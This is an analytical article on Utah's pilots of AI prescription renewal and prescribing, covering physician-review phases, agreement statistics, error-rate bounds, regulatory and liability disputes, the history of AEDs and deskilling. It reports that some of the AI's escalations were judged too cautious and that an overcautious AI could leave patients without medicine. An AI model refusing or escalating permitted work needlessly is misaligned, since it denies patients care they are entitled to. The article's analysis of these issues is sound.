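A patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture. If the software cannot match the prescription to the patient, the process stops. Otherwise, it checks Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If there is a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

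Next, the chatbot questions the patient in an assessment with eight parts:

1. The exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it.
2. The condition it treats.
3. Whether it is working.
4. New side effects.
5. Interactions with other medicines and supplements.
6. Recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests.
7. Allergies.
8. Symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

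The photograph and Surescripts can confirm the drug and dose, but most of the other answers depend on what the patient reports. Patients who have noticed unusual bruising can report it if the chatbot asks, but they cannot report a decline in kidney function that causes no symptoms unless a recent blood test has revealed it.

If the AI finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorize 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. A patient can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. The AI must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

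Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI did not clear. Without that visit, an overcautious AI could leave a patient without medicine. An outside physician who wrote the original prescription gets no alert that the AI has renewed it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic sends the renewal to Surescripts, where the physician's record system can retrieve it, but leaves it to the patient to tell the physician.

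The agreement's drug list has 192 entries, from vitamin supplements and allergy tablets to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic also left out injected drugs. Knowing that a prescription is a renewal is therefore not enough to judge its risk, since a forgotten vitamin tablet and an unsuitable blood thinner can have very different consequences.

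### The three phases

Part 3C of the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, sets out when physicians review the AI's decisions.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | If no physician responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | No renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Renewal goes ahead |
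| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Renewal goes ahead |

The AI advises in the first phase and renews prescriptions itself from the second. Patients may not notice the change, but the 251st patient could receive a renewal that no physician has approved. In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

Published accounts disagree about these numbers. Medical Economics and the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 prior reviews across the nine classes on the drug list. But part 3C refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and does not mention classes. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, read the requirement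 the same way.

Sources also disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in that phase. The agreement requires physicians to review all of them, and the state confirmed in April 2026 that phase two requires a clinician's review soon after the AI issues a prescription. The state has since changed other parts of the pilot but has published no amendment to these phases. The agreement sets no deadline for the phase-two review, a significant gap because a check the same evening can prevent far more harm than one a month later.

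The state said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase one ends, so reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself. The agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required score.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the rest too cautious.

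For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. This figure is a poor measure of safety because both kinds of disagreement lower it equally. Unnecessary escalation meant a delay and perhaps a video call for the 87 patients affected, but the 65 whose prescriptions the AI would have renewed too readily might have received a drug that was no longer right for them.

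The total also makes the AI look less useful than it was. If physicians would have renewed every prescription whose escalation they called too cautious, a program that approved all requests would have agreed with them in 742 of the 1,000 cases, only 11 percentage points below Doctronic's score. But that program would have renewed 258 prescriptions that physicians had doubts about, about four times as many as the AI did.

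Doctronic had a second physician examine the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the AI's decision appropriate. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites this figure and calls the results "very reasonable". But getting second opinions only on questioned renewals can only raise the agreement rate, and a second physician might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. The 91% is the fairer figure for agreement with a single physician, although the second opinions suggest that many objections were matters of judgment.

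State officials similarly reported in slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. Even if that holds in a larger sample, a clinician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the AI failed to find it, both the AI and the reviewer could approve a dangerous combination. Automation bias could raise agreement further, because the reviewers knew what the AI had recommended.

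The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review, which could test their judgments by having other physicians assess a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. But determining whether patients were safe requires following them after the renewal and counting side effects, hospital visits and missed doses.

There is less evidence on those outcomes. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.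 The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Those benefits are the main reason to accept any added risk. Doctronic's founders argue that too many patients stop taking medicines they need, partly because renewals are hard to get. The office cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Many patients stop because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which faster renewal may not change. The state could measure the effect by comparing gaps in treatment among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients who renew through a clinic.

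### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors. That would be reassuring, but the true error rate could still be well above zero. If a serious error occurs in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians often treat a rate as implausible if it would produce a result this clean less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate, about 3/*n*.

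| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Two error-free phases would therefore rule out an error rate of 1% but not one of 0.2%. Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how often physicians make them. Doctors' offices sometimes approve long queues of renewals with little attention to each one, so an AI with a true error rate of 0.2% could still be better than ordinary practice. The pilot has no comparison group to measure how often those offices make errors.

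The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the highest plausible serious-error rate after 250 cases with none found doubles to about 2.4%.

An overall rate can also hide a problem with one group of drugs. Five of the 192 entries are drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients requested every drug on the list equally often, only about seven of the first 250 requests would involve one of these five. Seven requests without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 35% for those drugs. Under the per-class reading of the agreement, physicians would have reviewed 250 renewals of these drugs alone, which would have provided much stronger evidence.

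Sampling in phase three is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If physicians review 5% of renewals, they will see only about one in 20 serious errors, or one in ten if they review 10%. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month, two of which contain a serious error. A monthly sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of missing both. Complaints and pharmacists' reports might reveal errors that the sample misses, but a harmful interaction that looks like ordinary illness might go unnoticed. The state could get more from the same number of reviews by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals.

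Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations too cautious. This would help some of the 87 patients in the example, but the system might also approve requests that it now rightly escalates. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, but Doctronic does not have to restart the count of 250 after one. A sensible rule would be to repeat prior review after any change that makes the AI more likely to approve renewals.

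### The board's demand for suspension

The state's medical licensing board, which advises the licensing division, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

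The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and recommended safeguards, many of which the state adopted. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

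The reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, in which a physician's approval protects patients. It does not answer the medical board's objection to the later phases or settle who should decide when the AI is ready for them. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program. The state consulted clinicians before the launch, but that does not give the medical board a vote on what happens next.

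The American College of Physicians focused on that next step in a joint letter to the board's chair, opposing AI approval of renewals without a physician's review at the time. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently, and that the cases in which physicians wanted more information show why their review matters. The point about agreement rates is sound. The second point depends on whether the extra information would have changed what happened to the patient, which the published results do not show.

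Other critics doubted that physicians' approval offers much protection even now. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen supported suspension and warned that busy physicians might simply approve whatever the AI proposes. It asked regulators to require records of when clinicians reject the AI's output. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of renewals, which is some evidence that they were not approving everything, unlike physicians who sign insurance denials in batches.

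Public Citizen also complained that the evidence for such systems comes largely from simulations and the companies' own studies. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on its study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study gave only weak support for renewals, because deciding what to do about a new sore throat differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. The pilot's own records, though few, are already more relevant.

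Relations between the board and the state have since improved. They have set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess the Doctronic data and about 40 proposals for new pilots. This gives physicians more influence over future agreements than they had over the first.

### Patient records, liability and riskier drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed changes to the pilot on 6 May. It first considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient has a prescription, but it cannot show that a recent blood test makes the drug unsafe or that a hospital told the patient to stop taking it.

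The office considered three options: Doctronic could require either the record or a free video visit before renewing a prescription, it could recommend them and note why a patient declined, or it could continue as before. The office chose the second. It estimated that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and some of them would lose access under a strict requirement. It also noted that pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met.

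The memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. Past records also help most in long-term treatment, because a dose that was right last year may be wrong if the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed.

The office's other reason for not requiring records, that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians normally check with blood tests, and the same memorandum calls for laboratory results before Doctronic may renew certain other drugs. Requiring records only for drugs that need such tests would have closed much of the gap while keeping most renewals easy.

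For those riskier drugs, the office proposed specific rules:

- **Flecainide**, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can also cause a dangerous one, should come off the list.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding, other drugs and planned procedures before each renewal. Any warning sign should send the case to a physician. Patients should start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days and have another review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.
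- **Steroids such as prednisone** should never be renewable by the AI alone when a physician prescribed a short course. Long-term users of prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician's visit at 90 days.

Because these rules vary by drug, they address unequal risk better than a single count of 250 patients for the entire list. They also return some authority to physicians without requiring them to approve every renewal.

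The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service. According to the terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had no doctor–patient relationship with users. The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewal decisions, because the company was exercising the kind of judgment for which physicians can face malpractice claims.

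The state later told the medical board that it had clarified the liability terms, improved the requirements for records and follow-up, and removed one drug from the list. Doctronic has what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, but courts have yet to work out how to treat malpractice claims involving AI, as Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, explained in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. A patient would still have to show who or what caused the harm, which may be difficult when the AI, the named prescriber and the pharmacist were all involved in the renewal.

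Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk. Her main concern is "scope creep", in which officials approve a narrow use of AI that soon becomes much broader. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs, including diabetes and weight-loss medicines, once it has shown that the system is safe. Good results with tablets would be weak evidence about injections, but expansion alone is not a reason to stop the pilot.

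### Legion Health and psychiatric drugs

Utah made its next agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Legion's system may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it may not change doses or start new drugs. It must transfer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

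The main advance over the Doctronic agreement is that Legion has to meet numerical standards. The choice of drugs is less new, since Doctronic's list already included several antidepressants. Physicians review Legion's first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives a prescription, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription is sent, and the rate must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month.

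More than 98% of 250 means at most four disagreements. If physicians would agree with an AI 97% of the time in the long run, it has about a 13% chance of passing, compared with about 89% for an AI at 99%, so the test distinguishes the two fairly well. Doctronic's renewals would have failed, since agreement was 91% with one reviewer and 97% by the more generous count, although Legion's narrower set of drugs may make agreement easier.

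A pass mark also gives a company a reason to choose lenient reviewers or to have the AI escalate every difficult case. Escalating more cases is fairly harmless because a clinician then handles them. Choosing lenient reviewers would invalidate the test, so the state should have independent physicians repeat some of the reviews before Legion moves to the next phase.

### First prescriptions for acne

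In October 2026, Utah moved from renewals to new prescriptions. Nolla Health may use AI to prescribe topical acne treatments for adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The AI uses facial photographs and answers to set questions, and it can choose only from preapproved treatments. Plans start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

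The Nolla pilot gives the AI more authority over the diagnosis than a renewal does, but limits the harm it can do. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose. With a first prescription, the AI must also recognise the condition, and other skin diseases can look like acne. But the wrong cream for a mild rash is usually less dangerous than the wrong heart drug.

A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe on its own and a physician will review the decisions daily. After that, physicians will check a sample every week. The daily deadline improves on the Doctronic agreement because a physician can correct a mistake before the patient has used much of the cream.

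The case numbers are smaller, however. If 100 cases produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 600 cases it could be 0.5%. Those error rates are easier to accept for skin creams than for blood thinners. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure does not show whether patients' skin improved or whether the AI missed another disease.

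Utah has also approved August AI, whose chatbot will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither company had begun by early October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

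### The FDA and H.R. 238

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before patients used it. The same question applies to Doctronic. From phase two, no professional reviews a renewal before it takes effect, so Doctronic's system is unlikely to qualify for the FDA's exemption for decision-support software.

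The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots can continue, but the companies have little security because the agency could reverse its position after a serious injury or a change of leadership. Without FDA intervention, Utah's review is the main check on whether the systems work, although the state office has far less experience than the FDA in evaluating medical products.

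A second federal obstacle is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as such a practitioner. The state would have to authorize the system to prescribe the drug, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorize it as a device.

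The bill would make AI prescribing lawful in any state that agreed to it, but Doctronic would face stricter requirements than it does in Utah. The company would have to persuade the FDA that its system was safe and effective, which would probably take more than 250 reviewed patients. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

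## How a refused step becomes accepted

A new law can make a refused step acceptable even if the technology has not improved. If Congress passed H.R. 238, for example, AI systems with FDA authorization could lawfully prescribe in any state that agreed. A step can also become accepted because new evidence shows that the risk is lower than people feared, because new institutions settle who is responsible for mistakes and who pays, or because people get used to a machine.

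New evidence supports accepting a refused step if the evidence is about that step. For example, the 2018 trial of eye-screening software supported using it on adults with no known retinopathy, but not on children.

Some institutional changes can make a step acceptable even though the software is no better. If a company must compensate patients for wrong results, or an inspector can stop a harmful system, the company has more reason to prevent errors and patients bear less of the loss. For example, the FDA's requirement that an anaesthesia professional be close by made Sedasys safer to use without changing the machine. A billing code, however, doesn't change how often a program errs. It mainly explains why clinics start buying the program, and it is a reason to accept the step only if patients who went without care now receive it.

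Habit explains why people come to accept a step they once refused, but it doesn't justify the step. A clinic that has used a program for five years without complaints may have a safe program, or it may have no way of noticing the errors, for example because nobody reads the scans. Five years of records on what happened to the patients would be a good reason to continue, but staff can get used to a program without keeping such records.

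### Defibrillators

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The cause is often ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of beating. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm, but it works less well with each passing minute, and some other rhythms do not respond to it. Physicians and others who could read a heart tracing used to decide whether to give a shock.

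An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the heart's electrical signal through pads on the chest, determines whether a shock could help, and gives the user spoken instructions. On many models, the user must press a button to deliver the shock, so the output is formally advice. But a bystander who cannot read a heart tracing has no grounds for disagreeing with it, so in practice the software decides whether to give a shock.

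Manufacturers introduced AEDs in the early 1980s, at first for clinical settings, according to *Racial and Geographic Disparities in Automated External Defibrillator Use During EMS Encounters*. In 1988 a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them for first responders. The 2026 review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a later study of cardiac arrests in Las Vegas casinos, in which 74% of people survived if they received a shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, compared with 49% if it came after that.

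The strongest evidence on bystanders comes from *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators, 2004). The investigators randomly assigned 993 shopping centres, apartment complexes and other sites in North America to one of two emergency plans. Volunteers at half the sites learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which uses chest compressions to keep some blood moving, while volunteers at the other half learned CPR and how to use an AED.

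| | CPR only | CPR and AED |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 497 | 496 |
| Trained volunteers | 8,361 | 11,015 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 107 | 128 |
| Survivors who left hospital | 15 | 30 |

The study compared the number of survivors rather than the survival rate, because volunteers with an AED might respond to and report more arrests. Twice as many people survived at the AED sites, although the plausible range is from 7% more to almost four times as many. Those sites also had about a third more trained volunteers, which may account for part of the difference.

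Nobody received an inappropriate shock, the most obvious risk of letting untrained people use the device. But bystanders gave shocks in only about 44 arrests at the AED sites, too few to rule out a rare error. The benefit also depended on where people collapsed. Residential complexes had 29% of the treatable arrests but only 5% of the survivors, according to *Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) Community Trial*, a summary by NHLBI, the US heart institute that monitored the trial.

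Congress acted before this result was available. The Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000, passed the year the trial began, protected people who used an AED in an emergency from civil lawsuits and called for guidelines on placing AEDs in federal buildings. *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* (Gilchrist, Schieb and colleagues, 2012) compares the laws that states passed. By 2010, 41 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) protected even untrained rescuers. Another seven did so on conditions such as calling an ambulance, and three protected only people with CPR training.

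Twenty jurisdictions had also begun to require AEDs in certain places, most often gyms and schools. The legal risk had also shifted. Assessments that Gilchrist and colleagues cite found that most lawsuits arose from the lack of an AED or trained staff when someone collapsed, not from the use of an AED. Gym owners who had once worried about buying an AED now had a stronger legal reason to have one.

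Acting before the trial ended was reasonable, because ventricular fibrillation usually kills people who do not get a shock, and there was little to lose. But the laws required less than the trial did. The trial's volunteers had training and refresher sessions, its devices were due for monthly checks, and each site had to be able to get one to a patient within three minutes. By 2010 only 28 jurisdictions required training at all AED sites, 31 required maintenance, and 13 required a plan for evaluating each cardiac arrest. Between 1996 and 2005, malfunctioning AEDs were associated with 370 deaths. Legal acceptance also did not ensure use. Before the ambulance came, bystanders applied an AED in only 2% of all arrests and 8% of those in public places.

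The history of AEDs supports letting software make a decision when the question is narrow, the machine can measure what it needs, and no expert can arrive in time. These conditions fit diabetic eye screening in primary care much better than breast screening, which already has radiologists to read the scans.

### Malpractice law as a brake and a push

American courts long let physicians defend themselves by showing that they had followed their colleagues' customary practice. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) explains how this deters innovation. A physician who tries a better method and has a bad result has departed from the standard of care, even though following a poor custom would have been safe. Under this rule, relying on AI is legally risky as long as few colleagues do it, however accurate the AI is.

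Courts had already stopped accepting custom as a complete defence in other trades. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owners of a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*, were negligent because it had no working radio to receive storm warnings. Few such boats had one, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". In a later case he set out a test that lawyers now express as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

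*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the reduction in the chance of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose consulting an AI costs $20 and lowers the chance of a missed diagnosis from 2% to 1%, and a missed diagnosis causes a loss of $50,000 on average. The expected saving is 1% of $50,000, or $500, so a physician who skips the consultation is negligent.

By 2009 almost half the states had stopped judging physicians by customary practice and adopted a standard of reasonable care. Even under the older rule, a useful technology could become compulsory within a generation. In 1910 a Washington state court declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as conclusive proof of negligence, after testimony that physicians used X-rays only for extreme care. In 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could establish a case for negligence, and by 1961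 physicians clearly had a duty to X-ray injuries.

Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to follow the same path once it is demonstrably better than physicians. It could do so faster, because a hospital can send its images to a program that runs elsewhere instead of buying expensive new equipment. A duty to consult the AI would then make it legally risky for physicians to disagree with it. If a physician wrongly overruled the AI, the patient's lawyer could point to the correct answer in the record, whereas a physician who followed a plausible wrong answer would have met the standard of care. Physicians with good grounds for doubt would therefore have a legal reason to stay silent, in addition to any automation bias.

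Courts can also keep a technology in use after it disappoints. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and brain injuries. Later studies undermined that hope, but malpractice verdicts continued, and American hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85% of births. A legal duty to use a technology is therefore weak evidence that it works, since the duty may only reflect what the courts believed when it arose.

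Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a duty to use AI arises only when an institution has endorsed the system and physicians have enough information to judge when it suits a patient. Better average accuracy alone does not create the duty. This standard would protect a physician from liability for ignoring a program that did well in a published study but that the hospital had never tested. It would also shift much of the responsibility to the hospital, which is better placed than one physician to check a program's record.

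Froomkin and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, a standard of care that requires both AI and meaningful review by a physician. They worry that if AI makes nearly all diagnoses, later systems will learn mostly from cases that earlier systems decided, and nobody will notice a shared mistake. They consider instead protecting physicians who overrule AI unless they are grossly negligent, but fear that this would encourage too many overrides.

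They accept that this would be expensive and that some patients would lose the benefit of a correct AI diagnosis. That loss looks larger now than it did in 2019, because the supervisors made AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. Blind checks on a random sample, like those suggested for insurers, would provide independent human judgments for training and checking AI without exposing every patient to a reviewer's mistakes.

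### Using AI and approving of AI that acts alone

A physician can use AI every day and still oppose letting it make clinical decisions. EMARKETER reports that most practising physicians now use AI in their clinical work, often daily. In an AMA survey from March 2026, 39% of physicians who used AI had it summarise research or standards of care, 30% used it to create treatment plans, 28% to document visits, and only 17% to help with diagnoses. In the Sermo survey a few months later, no physician wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight, and 92% said its greatest value was in reducing administrative work.

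Growing use would therefore not show that physicians approve of autonomous AI. A physician who has AI write up visits learns whether it writes good notes, which has little bearing on whether it should prescribe alone. The Sermo result also doesn't show what physicians think of arrangements between constant supervision and none. A respondent who rejects AI "without oversight" might still let AI renew prescriptions if physicians checked a sample each week.

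These figures come from a single year, so they cannot show whether opposition is weakening. Measuring that would require asking physicians and patients the same question every year about a specific arrangement, such as AI renewing a blood pressure drug with a physician checking one case in ten. Physicians may also change their minds because the terms improve, as the anaesthesiologists' society did over Sedasys, and a question only about "AI in medicine" would not distinguish that from growing familiarity.

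### Lost skill

Regular use may also change what physicians can do without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The study compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI during the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

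| | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that physicians who come to rely on the software pay less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which physicians' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

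However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the study's examinations before AI arrived and 1,382 after. Busier physicians may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the physicians probably missed mostly less dangerous growths.

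Another reason for caution is that the detection rate on days with AI was also lower than before the software arrived, although chance could explain that difference. If the software helps physicians find adenomas, a lower rate even with its help suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Lost skill could still explain part of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

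| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced physicians while they used AI was statistically significant. Three of these physicians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect in that group.

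The Polish study measured physicians who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured physicians who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. That would reassure experienced physicians, who can recover a skill they once had, but it is less reassuring for people who train with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that physicians who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

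Even a temporary loss of skill would make a step harder to reverse. If the fall in detection in Poland was entirely due to deskilling, a centre that switched the software off would find adenomas in 22.4% of patients, at least at first, rather than the 28.4% it found before the software arrived. The loss would also distort the evidence for keeping the software. A manager who looked only at the later months would see detection of 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, and would sensibly keep it, unaware that physicians had once found more on their own.

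The loss of skill is worse where AI works alone, because no physician practises the task. After ten years in which only software read scans, a hospital might have few radiologists who could take over, or even judge whether the software still worked well. Hospitals can reduce this risk by scheduling regular work without AI and measuring how well physicians do it. They need to take the first measurement before the software arrives, because using the software can affect every later one.

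### Ten small steps

Reformers often present each extension of AI's authority as a small step beyond the last. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer serious harm when physicians review every decision. A clinic then relaxes the review in ten steps, each of which raises the rate of serious harm by 0.2 percentage points.

| Steps taken | Patients harmed | Rise from the previous step | Rise from the start |
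|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 11% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 7% | 200% |

Together, the ten steps add 2 points to the risk of harm, tripling it. But each step looks smaller than the one before because the clinic compares it with a risk that earlier steps have already raised.

Testing each step on its own would probably not reveal the rise in risk. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, but fewer than 800 in each group to detect the whole rise from 1% to 3%. A clinic could therefore run ten trials honestly, one for each step, and find no statistically significant harm in any of them even though the risk had tripled.

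Trials that allow a new method to be slightly worse than the old one carry the same danger. If a screening programme made five changes in a row, and each raised the interval cancer rate by the 20% that MASAI's researchers were willing to accept, the rate would reach about 2.5 times the original. The remedy is to test each change against the original arrangement. The Control-IQ trial did something close to this. Its comparison group had no automation, so it measured the combined effect of several stages.

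Defenders of gradual change can fairly reply that benefits accumulate too. If each of the ten steps also prevents harm to 0.3% of patients, for instance by getting them medicine sooner, the steps together add 2 percentage points of harm and remove 3. Refusing every step because it carries some risk would then leave patients worse off.

Later steps may bring smaller benefits, however. Suppose each step causes 0.2 points of new harm, and the first five each prevent 0.5 points while the last five each prevent only 0.1, because the patients who had the most trouble getting care have already received it. All ten steps together leave patients 1 point better off, but stopping after five would leave them 1.5 points better off. A regulator therefore has to compare each step with the previous arrangement as well as with the original one.

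Defenders also point out that physicians make mistakes. If ordinary clinics seriously harm 4% of their patients, a system that seriously harms 3% is safer than the care most people get. This is a strong argument against banning the system but a weaker one for the tenth step, because this clinic could go back to harming 1% by restoring full review. Whether it should do so depends on what the review costs and what else the physicians could do with their time.

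### Governing each step

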